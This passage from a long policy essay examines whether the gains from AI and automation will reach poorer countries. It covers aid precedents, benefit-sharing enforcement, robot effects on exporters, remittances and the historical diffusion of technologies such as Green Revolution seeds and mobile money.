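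COVAX, the international program for sharing COVID-19 vaccines, is a closer parallel, because it tried to distribute a new technology that a few countries controlled. It planned to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 and delivered fewer than half of them. Rich countries had bought up the early supply, and India, where COVAX's main supplier made its doses, stopped exports when its own epidemic got worse. At the end of that year, most people in rich countries had been vaccinated, but fewer than one in ten in low-income countries had received even one dose. COVAX eventually delivered nearly 2 billion doses, which saved many lives. A country that relies on AI from abroad could also get it late because the producers served themselves first.

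Climate finance was late as well. In 2009 rich countries promised to provide $100 billion a year by 2020, but they first did so in 2022. Most of the public money came as loans. In 2024 rich countries agreed to a new goal of $300 billion a year by 2035, though developing countries had asked for $1.3 trillion.

Funding for AI itself is much smaller. The United Nations has proposed a voluntary fund to help poorer countries build AI capacity, with a target of up to $3 billion, or less than 0.003 percent of world output.

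*The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) adds two older cases of unequal sharing. Poorer countries have supplied genetic material for medical research, such as samples used to develop vaccines, but usually haven't received a fair share of the resulting products. The United Nations declared that space exploration should benefit all humankind, but most countries have gained little from space technology compared with the major powers.

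Some foreign aid has succeeded too. The US program against HIV has saved about 25 million lives since 2003, by the US government's own estimate. Rich countries have sometimes paid a lot for many years when the purpose was specific and the results were easy to see. Winning support for an open-ended income for billions of foreigners would be much harder.

### Would more wealth make giving easier?

The usual reply to this record is that AI might make rich countries richer than they have ever been, and that some of them would surely then agree to share a little. A country whose output grew tenfold could give away 1 percent and still have 9.9 times as much as before.

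The history of aid supports a weaker version of this claim. In the early 1960s, donor countries gave about half a percent of their national income. They now give a smaller share, but their income per person has more than tripled, and total aid has grown several times over. If the combined output of the United States and China rose from about $50 trillion to $500 trillion and they gave away 0.3 percent of it, the 6.4 billion people elsewhere would get about $230 each a year. That share is no higher than the average donor's today, though the United States gave only about 0.2 percent even before its recent cuts.

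If wealth is concentrated, fewer people also have to agree to share it. A single owner with $10 trillion could pay every African about $200 a year out of a 3 percent return. The recipients would then depend on the owner's goodwill, and later on the heirs'.

### What givers might get in return

Governments give out of self-interest as well as generosity, and Dennis and colleagues describe several selfish reasons to share the gains from AI, such as the allies and new customers it could win. American officials already promote American AI abroad, partly to keep Chinese companies out of growing markets, and China offers developing countries infrastructure and AI services through its own initiative. Countries can sometimes use this competition to get more from both.

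Safety might be a better reason to share. An engineered virus or a runaway AI system could spread across borders, so the AI-building countries need others to follow safety rules. In exchange, they could offer access to AI and a share of its profits, much as the United States offered civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s under the Atoms for Peace program. A promise to share could also persuade a country to give up a risky AI project of its own, because it would have less to lose if another country won the race. Dennis and colleagues caution that sharing the technology, more than sharing cash, could bring a country close enough to the leaders to make it join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

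Self-interest is a more dependable motive for sharing than charity, but it favors countries that have something to offer or could cause trouble. Wiaterek and Snoeij think India could demand good terms, partly because it is OpenAI's second-largest market. France and the United Arab Emirates could trade away their own AI programs. Mali can offer a vote at the United Nations and perhaps some minerals. Poor countries might do better by bargaining as a group, since a bloc that included India, Indonesia and Nigeria would have far more customers to offer. Such a bloc would be hard to hold together once the United States or China offered India a separate deal.

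Strategic sharing also tends to stop when the strategy changes. If either country won the race decisively, it would need allies less and might lose interest in sharing just when it could share the most.

### Holding the payers to their promise

Even a signed promise may be easy to avoid. O'Keefe and colleagues respond to the most obvious ways a company could do so. It might move its profits to a subsidiary that never signed, so the contract should cover the whole corporate group, wherever it earns its money. It might pay out the profits as dividends first, but American law does not allow a company to pay shareholders with money it owes to someone else. Or it might sell its AI to a company that had not signed, but the sale price would count as profit, so the shareholders would lose out unless the buyer paid more than the AI was worth to the seller.

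These are good answers, but they all concern profits already earned. A company can also keep its profits low by spending heavily on research and computing power, as the leading AI companies are doing anyway. Yelizarova concludes that profits are too easy to shift, hide or reinvest, and that shares are a better basis for a claim. O'Keefe and colleagues see promise in basing payments on a company's market value, which managers cannot push down without angering shareholders, though the company might then have to pay in a year when it made a loss. *The Intelligence Dividend*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds a small levy on the electricity that data centers use, on the grounds that this electricity is metered at the same site even when a data center's tenants change.

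Promises by governments are harder to enforce than promises by companies. If a later US Congress stopped Plan A's foreign payments, no court could make it resume them. Windfall taxes have a similar weakness because they stop at national borders, as Francesco Fuso Nerini of Oxford's Environmental Change Institute has argued. He suggests adding voluntary contributions from AI companies and using existing channels for development and climate finance. Using those channels would save time, but the proposal would still rely on goodwill, which has been insufficient before.

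Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* considers whether the people who own the machines could support everyone else indefinitely. It is possible. Rich people pay taxes today partly because other taxpayers fund a legal system that punishes anyone who doesn't, and the owners could make one another contribute in the same way. But everyone else would depend on an agreement among the wealthy and have no power to enforce it. Governments face the same problem with one another, and they have no common legal system.

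This is a strong reason to prefer assets over promises. A country that owns shares receives their dividends unless someone takes the shares away, while a promised payment depends on someone deciding to make it every year. The United States could still freeze the shares, but it would have to break or change its own property law, and other foreign investors would notice.

### Getting the money to people

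Money sent to a poor country may not reach its people, because officials can steal it or use it to pay soldiers. O'Keefe and colleagues recommend ordinary safeguards for the fund that distributes the money, including published reasons for its decisions, approval of payments by at least two people, rewards for whistleblowers and outside audits. These safeguards protect the money until it leaves the fund, but what happens to it afterward depends on who receives it.

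Paying individuals directly would give fewer officials the chance to take a cut. Charities such as GiveDirectly already send cash to poor households, often by mobile phone. But hundreds of millions of people, many of them among the poorest, have no official proof of identity. A worldwide scheme would have to find them without also paying thousands of fake identities. A hostile government could block the payments or tax them away. Even a well-meaning one might close a clinic because its patients now had money, although villagers would struggle to fund a hospital by pooling their small dividends.

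The Global Justice Project would pay governments so that they can fund schools and clinics, and it rejects the idea that poor countries waste public money. It estimates that public spending on health and education returns 15 to 20 percent a year or more in poor countries, compared with about 10 percent worldwide. Those returns come from making workers more productive, however, so full automation would probably lower them. Withholding money from governments that misuse it would also deprive the people who suffer most from corruption of their share. Dennis and colleagues also worry that outsiders would be deciding how a country spends its money, which would matter more as the payments grew. If a government was unwilling to publish its accounts, a fund could pay individuals instead, but it would still need that government's permission to operate.

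Another problem with giving people shares instead of cash is that those who need money may sell them for too little. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Most people did not know what the vouchers were worth and badly needed cash, so they sold them cheaply to brokers, and a few men ended up owning much of Russian industry. Yelizarova compares this with Czechoslovakia, where a similar program went better because the economy was more stable and the government explained the vouchers to the public. A landless family in Mali would have a strong reason to sell a share in the world's AI for a few months' food. A global fund could prevent that by keeping the shares and paying out only the income, but the family would then have to trust whoever ran the fund.

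## Can countries still grow by selling their labor abroad?

Poor countries would depend much less on other people's generosity if they could keep earning money from foreign customers. South Korea became rich by selling its labor abroad, and some forecasters think AI will stop other countries from doing the same. That may eventually happen, but countries sell their labor in different ways. A Bangladeshi sews shirts for export, a Filipino answers American phone calls from Manila, and a Tajik moves to Moscow to lay bricks. A machine that replaces one of these workers may not threaten the others for years.

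### Factory jobs were already getting scarcer

As a country gets richer, the share of its workers in manufacturing usually rises, peaks and then falls, because people move from farms to factories and later to services. Rodrik (2015), in *Premature Deindustrialization*, studied this pattern in 42 countries from about 1950 to 2012 and found that countries since 1990 have generally peaked at about a third of the income at which earlier ones did, and with a smaller share of their workers in factories. Britain, Sweden and Italy peaked at an income of about $14,000 per person, in 1990 dollars, while India and many African countries seem to have peaked at about $700.

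A person who moves from a farm to a factory usually produces more straight away. Factories in poor countries also tend to catch up with the productivity of factories in rich ones, even when the rest of the economy doesn't. A country that stops industrializing early loses both sources of growth.

Rich countries lost factory jobs largely because their factories needed fewer people to make the same amount. Rodrik argues that this cannot explain the losses in small, poor countries. Such a country sells at world prices and is too small to affect them, so if its factories become more productive, they can sell more abroad and hire more people. In his model, the share of workers in manufacturing grows only if

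factory productivity growth − productivity growth elsewhere > fall in the relative world price of manufactured goods

A country can lose factory jobs to automation abroad even if its own factories install no robots. If robots abroad push the price of manufactured goods down by 4 percent a year relative to everything else, and productivity on the country's farms and in its shops grows by 1 percent a year, its factories must become 5 percent more productive every year to keep their share of the workforce.

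Asian countries and Mauritius largely escaped this pattern, and countries that mostly exported manufactured goods did better than those that didn't. Latin America did worst. This suggests that poorer countries lost factory jobs partly to successful Asian exporters, not only to machines. After 2000, manufacturing's share of employment rose again in a number of African countries, although many of the new jobs were in small, unregistered workshops that sell to local customers rather than export.

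Many of the poorest countries therefore have few factory jobs for AI to destroy. According to the FII Institute, manufacturing employed 22 percent of workers in Vietnam in 2024 but only 7.4 percent in sub-Saharan Africa. African countries mainly stand to lose the chance to expand factory employment as Vietnam did.

### What robots in rich countries have done to exporters

When a German carmaker installs robots, it may stop buying parts that workers abroad used to assemble. But it may also sell more cars and so need more wiring from Morocco. Economic studies conflict on which effect is larger.

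The most encouraging study is *Robots, Tasks and Trade* (Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers, 2018). It found that when an industry in a rich country used 10 percent more robots per worker, its imports from less developed countries rose by 6.1 percent, with most of the increase in parts and components. The result held up when the researchers predicted robot use from each country's earlier labor costs, the kind of work each industry does and the number of robots worldwide, to account for the possibility that firms buy robots in response to changes in trade. However, the industry's exports to those countries rose by 11.8 percent, so poor countries' purchases from the industry grew faster than their sales to it. In the researchers' simulations, people in poor countries probably end up better off, because demand for their inputs rises and the goods they buy are cheaper.

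Dijkstra and Wacker reach a similar conclusion in *Robots, shoring patterns and employment*, using data on 15 manufacturing industries in 35 countries over the decade to 2018. Industries that added robots faster also grew faster, and their purchases from domestic and foreign suppliers rose about equally, so foreign suppliers kept roughly the same share.

Foreign investment has held up too. Economists compare industrialization to a flock of flying geese, in which leading countries give up simple industries as their wages rise and the next countries take them over. Hallward-Driemeier and Nayyar (2019), in *Have Robots Grounded the Flying Geese*, found that only 3 percent of their sample had reached the point at which more robots at home reduced growth in factory investment abroad. For another 25 percent, more robots still increased that growth, but by less and less. De Nicola, Tan and Tang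 (2026), in *Are Robots Shifting Foreign Direct Investments*, found that robots at home lead companies to start more projects abroad and put more capital into them, but the projects do not become more labor-intensive. A country might therefore attract more factories than before and still get fewer jobs than earlier exporters did from the same amount of investment.

Mexico's experience has been worse. The United States has 295 robots for every 10,000 workers and Mexico has 59, according to the 2024 World Robotics Report, and the two countries' factories often do parts of the same job. *Robots and Reshoring* (Faber, 2020) estimates how exposed each Mexican area was to American robots, based on the area's export jobs in each industry in 1990, the number of robots that American industry later installed, and how much that industry had relied on Mexican imports. In an area with average exposure,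 the share of people with jobs grew by 0.43 percentage points less between 1990 and 2015 than it would have without American robots. That amounts to about 270,000 jobs nationwide, or roughly half a percent of Mexican employment. Machine operators with little education lost the most. Exports fell by a similar proportion, which supports the view that the robots took over work Mexicans had been doing for American customers.

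The job losses are less certain than the lost exports. *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?* (Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler, 2019) found that adding one robot per thousand workers in the United States lowers growth in Mexico's exports per worker to the United States by 6.7 percent. That increase is about twice what American firms actually added between 2004 and 2014. The study found no effect on overall wage employment, perhaps because people who lost export jobs found other ones.

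Those other jobs may be much worse. Boix, González-Rostani and Owen (2026), in *The Political Economy of Automation and Fragmented Production*, found lower wages and employment in the Mexican regions most exposed to American robots, as well as more homicides and drug-related violence. They think criminal organizations find it easier to recruit where legal work has disappeared. People in these regions also voted more for left-wing populists in presidential elections. Rodrik worries about politics too, because factory workers formed unions and parties that could bargain with the elite, which is much harder for street vendors to do.

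Which industry automates helps explain the conflicting results. According to *North-South Trade* (2023), firms in poorer countries export less when the same industry in the customer's country automates, but more when automation happens elsewhere in their supply chain. For example, a Mexican plant loses orders when American robots assemble the same product, but may gain orders if it makes parts for the factory that uses the robots. The damage can also vary greatly by region. *Automation-induced reshoring and potential implications for developing economies*, which models a return of production to rich countries, finds that lower-income Asia would suffer most.

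These studies are good evidence that automation has not closed the export path so far, but much weaker evidence about the effects of full automation. Most of their data come from before 2020, when a typical industrial robot repeated a few movements in a carefully arranged workplace. Poor countries gained because people still made the parts more cheaply than machines could. If machines could make the parts too, rich countries could increase output without creating more work in poor ones.

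### How long can cheap labor compete?

In Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers' model, customers buy from whoever is cheapest after the cost of transport. If materials cost the same everywhere, a poor country can keep exporting a product as long as

labor cost per unit + freight per unit < machine cost per unit

The machine here is one near the customer, so its products need no long-distance shipping. Suppose it costs $0.50 to sew a shirt in Dhaka and ship it to New York, while a machine in New York does the sewing for $2. If the machine's cost halves every three years, it will be $1 after three years and $0.50 after six. From then on, the machine is cheaper. More generally,

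years left = halving time × log2(machine cost ÷ (labor cost + freight))

Workers could not keep the order for long by accepting less pay. If $0.40 of the $0.50 is labor and $0.10 is freight, halving wages gives them only about two more years. Even if they worked for nothing, they would lose the order once the machine cost less than $0.10 per shirt, about 13 years from the start. A tariff adds to the cost of imported shirts, as freight does, so they would lose the order sooner.

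Bangladesh could buy the machines itself, but that might not save its exports. Faber points out that if a robot costs the same and works equally well everywhere, a company should install it near its customers and save the freight. Installation and maintenance can add 40 to 150 percent to the price of a robot, and the specialists who do this work are easier to find in the United States than in Mexico. But Dhaka has thousands of people who know the garment business, and robots don't quickly replace a network of suppliers. Adidas built two highly automated shoe factories, in Germany and Atlanta, which employed about 160 people, compared with more than 1,000 at a typical factory in Asia. It closed both by 2020 and took some of the technology to its suppliers in Asia.

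The three-year halving time is an assumption, and robot prices have fallen much more slowly. Boix and colleagues report that the average price of an industrial robot fell from over $130,000 in 1995 to under $27,000 in 2017, halving about every ten years. At that rate, the shirt maker would have roughly 19 years instead of six. But the cost of a shirt can fall faster than the price of a robot. If a new robot costs as much as the old one but sews twice as fast, the cost per shirt falls by nearly half.

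Lack of ability, more than price, has kept robots from replacing garment workers. Cloth stretches and folds, and people's fingers adjust to it without much thought. If an AI system could do the same, machines could sew a shirt for a few dollars that they previously could not sew at any reasonable price. How soon they replaced workers would then depend on how fast that cost fell. AI Frontiers cites experts who think Bangladesh could lose as much as 60 percent of its garment jobs within 15 years. That is possible if robots learn to handle cloth soon and then become cheaper quickly. If costs fall as slowly as they did between 1995 and 2017, it would probably take longer.

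### Office work for foreign clients

Digital services, which don't need ports or steel mills, were supposed to be the alternative for countries that had missed out on factories. According to AI Frontiers, people who work remotely for companies in rich countries earn two to four times as much as factory workers. Kenya wants to attract a million outsourcing jobs in five years, and Rwanda built up its internet connections partly to bring in foreign employers.

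Remote service work competes with software, and freight costs do not protect it. An AI system that can handle an insurance claim can do so for clients everywhere as soon as they trust it. Low wages in Manila are then only a small advantage, and they may already be higher than the cost of running the software. How long the jobs last depends mostly on how much of the work AI can do well.

Employers in South Asia have already begun to shift hiring away from work exposed to AI. The World Bank's *AI's Economic Impact* (2026), a chapter of the World Development Report, draws on job postings from about 196,000 firms there. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, postings at the 75th percentile of AI exposure fell by 1.6 percent relative to those at the 25th. The drop was largest at the local branches of multinational companies, which can easily move automated tasks to another country. It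 was smaller at local firms, which had been slower to adopt AI.

The average decline of 1.6 percent is small, but monthly listings fell by about 20 percent for the white-collar occupations that AI can most readily replace. A company can stop hiring without dismissing anyone, so this does not mean that a fifth of those workers lost their jobs, and young graduates would be the first to notice the drop in listings.

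Data from 84 economies between 2021 and 2025 show that ChatGPT clearly reduced postings for replaceable jobs in high-income countries, while the effect elsewhere was much smaller and not statistically significant. But national averages can mislead, because the few jobs at risk in poorer countries can be unusually valuable. The World Bank finds that information technology, finance and professional services provided only 2 percent of Kenya's jobs but 19 percent of its growth between 2006 and 2019. Egypt, Jordan and Morocco have also built up service exports, and the World Bank considers them vulnerable because they have few good jobs for their educated young people.

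The industries of the two largest exporters were still growing when these effects appeared. By their trade associations' counts, India's technology industry employed about 5.8 million people in the year to March 2025, and Philippine outsourcing companies employed about 1.8 million in 2024, both up from the year before. This growth is reassuring about the first generation of chatbots, but less so about AI agents that can carry out a whole project.

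Studies disagree about how AI affects offshoring. The World Bank cites some in which AI increases offshoring to developing countries by making workers there more productive, some that find no effect, and others in which AI takes work from people on online platforms. These results may all be correct for different tasks. In one call center, an AI assistant helped agents resolve 15 percent more problems per hour. At that rate, a client with a fixed number of calls would need 13 percent fewer agents, but the lower cost might persuade other clients to move their calls to Manila. If the AI could instead handle 60 percent of calls on its own, call volume would have to grow 2.5-fold to keep everyone employed. Beyond some level of automation, new clients would not bring enough work to replace what was lost.

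AI might also create exports. With good AI translation, an accountant in Peru could work for a company in Germany without knowing German. The World Bank reports that some researchers expect translation to support a new, services-led path to development. This path is plausible for a while, if foreign companies still want to hire people for such work.

Even without AI, services were an imperfect substitute for factories. A garment factory could hire someone who had never finished school. Rodrik observed that software and finance mostly need educated workers, whereas poor countries have many people with little education. India's technology industry is one of the great export successes of recent decades, but it employs only about 1 percent of the country's workers.

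### Working abroad and sending money home

The World Bank estimates that migrants sent about $685 billion home to low- and middle-income countries in 2024, more than three times what those countries received in foreign aid. A migrant's family can lose income when an employer abroad automates the migrant's job, even if nobody at home works for a foreign employer.

*The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure this risk. It uses estimates from researchers at the International Labour Organization of how exposed each occupation is to AI, and averages them over each country's workers. By that measure, Tajikistan is less exposed than about four-fifths of countries, because relatively few Tajiks do office work. But in 2024 it received $6.8 billion from workers abroad, equal to 47.9 percent of its GDP, and most of the money came from Russia. When the paper adjusts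 for AI exposure in the countries sending the money, Tajikistan becomes more exposed than about three-quarters of countries. The same adjustment raises exposure in 18 of the 19 countries where remittances exceed a tenth of GDP. Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador are also at risk, because they receive remittances equal to about a quarter of their GDP, mostly from the United States.

The calculation probably exaggerates the near-term danger because it assumes that Tajik migrants have the same mix of jobs as Russia's overall workforce, when many of them work in construction. Chatbots that replace office workers do not directly threaten construction jobs, though they could reduce demand for new homes if those office workers can no longer afford them. Russia has also tightened its rules for Central Asian migrants in the past few years for reasons unrelated to AI, which is a more immediate concern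 for Tajikistan.

AI could even increase demand for migrants at first. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for the United States, wages outside cognitive work rise by about a third, which would give employers good reason to hire builders and nurses from abroad. But many office workers lose their jobs in the same scenario, and they might compete for some of that work and vote to keep foreigners out.

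Robots would be a greater threat to migrants than to people doing similar work in the migrants' home countries. A robot that costs too much to replace a Malawian in Lilongwe may be worth buying to replace him once he has moved to Seattle. Migration is so valuable to poor people because it lets them earn a rich country's wage, but that higher wage also gives employers more reason to replace them.

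The Argument predicts that politics will also turn against migrants. The best case for admitting them has been that they do useful work and pay taxes. If a country needs little human labor, a new arrival becomes another person for the government to support, and voters have never been eager to pay benefits to foreigners. Care work might be an exception for a time. A rich society could also admit people out of kindness or to reunite families, but these reasons have rarely been enough to keep borders open to large numbers of poor workers.

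The FII Institute makes a risky proposal that poor countries finance schools with bonds lasting 30 years or more and repay them from taxes on graduates' earnings, including earnings abroad. The United States already taxes its citizens' earnings abroad. For a country that educates many nurses who then leave, this would be a sensible way to recover the cost. But if foreign employers stopped hiring those nurses after 15 years, the government would still owe the money.

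### Selling hardware for the AI boom

AI is also creating exports, some of them growing very fast, and poorer countries are currently among the sellers. AI infrastructure requires chips, servers, cables and cooling equipment. According to the World Bank, goods used in AI rose from about 13 percent of world trade in 2023 to nearly 17 percent by the end of 2025. Low- and middle-income countries supplied about a third of these goods, or 39 percent under a narrower definition.

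But few countries take part. The largest exporters among developing countries in 2025 were, in order, China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand. China builds frontier AI, so the share of poorer countries that do not is well below a third. The other four already had electronics factories, reliable ports and experienced managers. A country without these, such as Mali, cannot join them just because demand for servers is growing.

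Export figures also overstate what a country earns. If a Mexican factory imports $90 worth of parts and sells the finished server abroad for $100, Mexico's exports rise by $100, but only $10 is left for wages, profits and local suppliers. Foreign owners may take some of that. Still, the work can teach people skills, and a country that starts with assembly may move on to making the parts, as South Korea and Taiwan did.

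The boom shows that new technology can create demand for labor in unexpected places. Mexican regions that lost work to American robots might now regain some of it by building computers for American AI companies. But these sales depend on continued spending on data centers, and server assembly may be easier to automate than sewing shirts, because servers are rigid and identical. Under full automation, Mexico might still have the factories and the location, but it could no longer count on income from wages.

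### Could the home market replace exports?

A country might not need foreign customers for its labor if demand at home were high enough. Poor countries have plenty of work to do. The FII Institute cites a World Health Organization forecast that Africa will be short of 6.1 million health workers by 2030, and the continent's growing cities need houses, water pipes and buses. The Institute expects construction to create more jobs than any other industry in many African countries over the next 20 years. Building sites vary too much for robots to take over soon, and houses and nursery schools can't be imported.

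In the Institute's plan, exports and jobs come from different parts of the economy. Mines, farms and factories that process local raw materials would use AI to produce more with fewer workers, and their exports would pay for imports. Most people would work in construction, health, education and other services. The Institute describes this as a sketch that still needs proper modeling. The difficult part is moving money from the export industries to services, because a government has to tax the mines and then decide to spend the proceeds on clinics.

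Without such a transfer, local services can grow only as fast as their customers' incomes. A barber in Bamako may learn to cut hair twice as fast, but he will not get twice as many customers unless people in Bamako have more to spend. This is Rodrik's main objection to relying on services that a country cannot export. A shirt factory that exports does not have this problem, because even a huge increase in its output is small compared with what Americans and Europeans buy.

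Growth at home also requires foreign currency. An economy that grows by 7 percent a year doubles in about ten years. Its imports of fuel, medicine and machinery double too, unless their prices fall or it finds substitutes, so it must roughly double its export earnings or borrow. AI could ease this constraint. The Argument suggests that cheap AI might reduce the need to import expertise and make new local industries possible. An engineer in Lagos with a good AI model could design a packaging machine that a local factory would otherwise import from Italy. Large countries would gain most, because India or Nigeria can support many more kinds of factory than Mali can.

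Some human work might still earn money from abroad. Tourists want to see a particular place, and they may prefer a human guide even if a robot knows more history. The FII Institute is also optimistic about film and music. It reports that Nigeria's film industry added about $1.4 billion to GDP in 2023–24 and employed over a million people, directly or indirectly. That is roughly $1,400 of output per worker per year, so the industry is a large employer but not yet a route to high incomes. Sub-Saharan Africa's music industry was worth about $600 million in 2024, whereas Bangladesh exported nearly $40 billion of clothing. AI will lower the cost of producing a good film in Lagos, but it will also lower costs for everyone else competing for the audience.

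A reader of The Argument is more optimistic about production for the home market. A village could pool its savings to buy a few robots, then use their earnings to buy more. If the robots returned 20 percent a year after repairs and the villagers reinvested everything, the number of robots would double in about four years. But the village would need customers who could pay, and its profits would shrink as other villages did the same. The villagers would also be living on their capital instead of their labor. That could work for people with some savings or land, but a garment worker who spends her whole wage on food and rent would have to start investing before she lost her job, with no money to spare.

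## How far earlier technologies spread across borders

South Korea became rich using looms, blast furnaces and transistors invented elsewhere. Most poor countries eventually got the same technologies without becoming rich. According to Coefficient Giving, GDP per person in 1800 was about five times higher in Britain than in Mali. It is now about 25 times higher, even though Malians have trucks, electric lights and mobile phones.

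Mali did not get poorer, but Britain's income grew about 0.7 percentage points a year faster, which was enough to raise the ratio of British to Malian income fivefold in about 225 years. Figures for 1800 are very rough, and Schellekens describes the world of that time as having "almost no income gap" between regions. If that is right, the gap has grown even more.

### Arrival and intensity of use

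Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, followed 25 technologies, from mechanical spindles (1779) to the internet (1983), across 139 countries. For each technology and country, they estimated the adoption lag (the years between the technology's invention and its arrival) and the intensity of use (how widely people used it after it arrived).

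They start from the amount of a technology in a country, such as the number of phone lines, relative to GDP. Over time this traces a curve that has much the same shape everywhere, steep at first and then flatter. A later arrival moves the curve to the right, and less intensive use moves it down. In simplified form,

ln(use ÷ GDP) = intensity + b × ln(years since invention − adoption lag) + adjustments

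where b is a constant for each technology and the adjustments remove the effects of wages and shared trends. The curve bends most soon after a technology arrives, so the researchers can work out the lag from the bend. Any vertical distance that remains between two countries' curves is a difference in intensity.

Adoption lags averaged 42 years, but they fell from 130 years for spindles to 47 for electricity, 14 for mobile phones and 6 for the internet. They fell fastest outside the West. The West here means 17 rich countries, including Japan. Over the same period, Western countries' lead in how intensively they used technologies grew. The table shows what the fitted trends imply.

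| Year of invention | Lag in Western countries | Lag elsewhere | Intensity elsewhere, relative to the West |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1900 | 20 years | 34 years | 37% |
| 1983 | 11 years | 14 years | 24% |

Individual technologies vary a lot around these trends, and the last row probably exaggerates the gap for the newest ones. The average country's intensity of internet use is 47 percent of the Western level, though that average includes the Western countries themselves.

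Comin and Mestieri then put the trends into a growth model to see how much of the income gap they could explain. The ratio of Western to non-Western income rose almost fourfold, from 1.9 in 1820 to 7.2 in 2000. In the model it rises 2.95-fold, about 75 percent of the actual increase. They had not adjusted their estimates to make the two match. Adoption lags account for about half of the model's widening by 1900. The lags shrank in the twentieth century, but the income gap kept growing because intensity diverged. Without that divergence, the model's income ratio in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820.

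The calculation does not explain why people in poor countries use technologies less. Bad roads, expensive credit and companies that lobby against a competing technology could all contribute. A corrupt government might also hold back both technology and income, in which case more phone lines alone would not have made Mali much richer. But the result is a good reason not to assume that a technology will raise output much just because it arrives quickly. ChatGPT reached Lagos almost at once, but that is weak evidence of how much Nigerian firms will produce with it.

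Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the data to 31 technologies and found that the gap in intensity narrowed for those invented after 1990. For 4G mobile networks, developing countries reached 135 percent of the level in advanced economies. However, the three technologies behind this result are all mobile networks, and the data count people who live within range of a signal, whether or not they use it. The narrowing therefore mostly shows that the networks have arrived, not that people use them. In sub-Saharan Africa, 60 percent of people live within range of mobile broadband and do not use it, according to the blog Under Development. The cheapest internet-enabled device costs the poorest fifth of the region's people about 99 percent of a month's income.

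### Seeds that farmers could copy

How a technology spreads depends on who pays for it, who owns it and what people need in order to use it. These three factors differed greatly among five technologies that reached poor countries.

| Technology | Who paid | Who owned it | What had to exist locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green Revolution crops | Foundations and aid agencies for the breeding, farmers for fertilizer | Nobody | Water, fertilizer, suitable crops |
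| Mobile phones and M-Pesa | Phone companies and their customers | Phone companies | Towers, affordable phones, shops to handle cash |
| Electricity | Governments, lenders and customers | Nobody, once early patents had expired | Power stations, lines, customers able to pay |
| HIV medicines | Companies and rich governments for research, donors for much of the treatment | Patent holders | Clinics, tests, trained staff |
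| COVID-19 vaccines | Mainly rich governments | Drug companies | Cold storage and health workers |

The Green Revolution began in the 1960s, when breeders at international institutes produced rice and wheat with short, stiff stems. Traditional varieties tended to fall over when heavily fertilized, but the new ones could support much heavier grain. According to *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021), the donors acted both to relieve hunger and out of fear of rural revolutions during the Cold War.

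Anyone could use the new Mexican wheat varieties for free, and farmers could save seed from their harvest and sell some to their neighbors. India and Pakistan released them in about 1965. By 1978, modern varieties covered about two-thirds of the wheat area in Bangladesh, India, Nepal and Pakistan.

Gollin and colleagues measured the effect by comparing crops that had received improved varieties with crops that had not yet received them. They then used the mix of crops that each country grew beforehand to estimate how the new varieties affected its economy. By 2010, the varieties had raised food-crop yields in developing countries by 44 percent. If they had arrived ten years later, GDP per person in those countries would have been 17 percent lower in 2010. That loss is large, but much smaller than the four-fifths loss that Coefficient Giving's model predicts for a ten-year delay in full automation.

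People who did not farm also gained. *Green Revolution* (Pingali 2012) estimates that world food and feed prices would have been 35 to 65 percent higher without the breeding programs.

Africa gained much less at first. By 1998, modern crop varieties covered 82 percent of the planted area in Asia but only 27 percent in Africa. Breeders had started with rice, wheat and maize, which laboratories in rich countries had studied for decades. Many Africans depended on cassava, sorghum and millet, and good varieties of these came much later. Asian countries had also invested heavily in irrigation. Even in Asia, farmers in dry areas benefited late, and poor tenants often could not borrow money for fertilizer.

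AI tools built for rich countries can fail elsewhere for a similar reason, as the medical tool in Nigeria did. A new Green Revolution might also be harder to organize than the first. Stanford FSI's *Food security experts review mixed outcomes of the Green Revolution* reports that intellectual property hardly restricted the spread of crop varieties until the 1990s but now threatens the networks that shared them.

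### Phones and power lines

Mobile phones spread through Africa commercially. Most Africans had never had a landline, because landlines required a wire to every home. One mobile tower could serve thousands of people, who paid in advance in small amounts. Phones reached roughly half of adults in sub-Saharan Africa within two decades. Smartphones, which cost more, took about 15 years to reach half of the region.

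M-Pesa, a Kenyan service that launched in 2007 with some British aid money, lets people send money by phone. A customer gives cash to a shopkeeper, who adds the amount to the customer's account. The customer can then send it to a relative, who collects the cash from another shop hundreds of kilometers away. Under Development cites an estimate that M-Pesa lifted 194,000 households out of poverty, about 2 percent of Kenyan households. The poorest gained most, and women gained more than men. Kenya's government owned a large part of Safaricom, the company that runs M-Pesa, so some of the profits stayed in the country.

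M-Pesa helped people get through bad times, for instance by making it easier for relatives to send money after a poor harvest. But Rethink Priorities finds much weaker evidence that mobile money made whole economies more productive. Most people used their accounts for payments rather than to save money to invest. An AI adviser on the same phone might likewise improve its user's life without making them much richer.

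Electricity can greatly increase production, yet about 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa still do not have it, some 140 years after the first power stations. No one needs permission to use the idea, but supplying power takes generators, a line to the village and enough customers to pay for both. A family with two lamps and a phone charger uses so little power that a company may never recover the cost of connecting it.

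In 1935 only about one American farm in ten had electricity from a power company, and the companies thought most of the rest would be unprofitable to serve. The federal government then offered cheap loans to farmers' cooperatives, and nearly every farm had power within about 20 years. A poor country with expensive credit cannot easily make such loans.

AI software, like improved seed, costs almost nothing to copy, but robots are more like power lines because somebody has to pay for each one.

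### Medicines and vaccines

By late 1996, patients in rich countries could take a combination of three drugs that made HIV a manageable disease. In 2000 the drugs cost $10,000 to $15,000 per person a year, according to *Does the political will exist to bring quality-assured and affordable drugs*, and very few Africans received them. UN agencies, academics and major donors argued that money for poor countries should go to prevention rather than treatment, as *The first decade of antiretroviral therapy in Africa* recounts. Patients' groups in countries such as South Africa, Thailand and Brazil campaigned for treatment.

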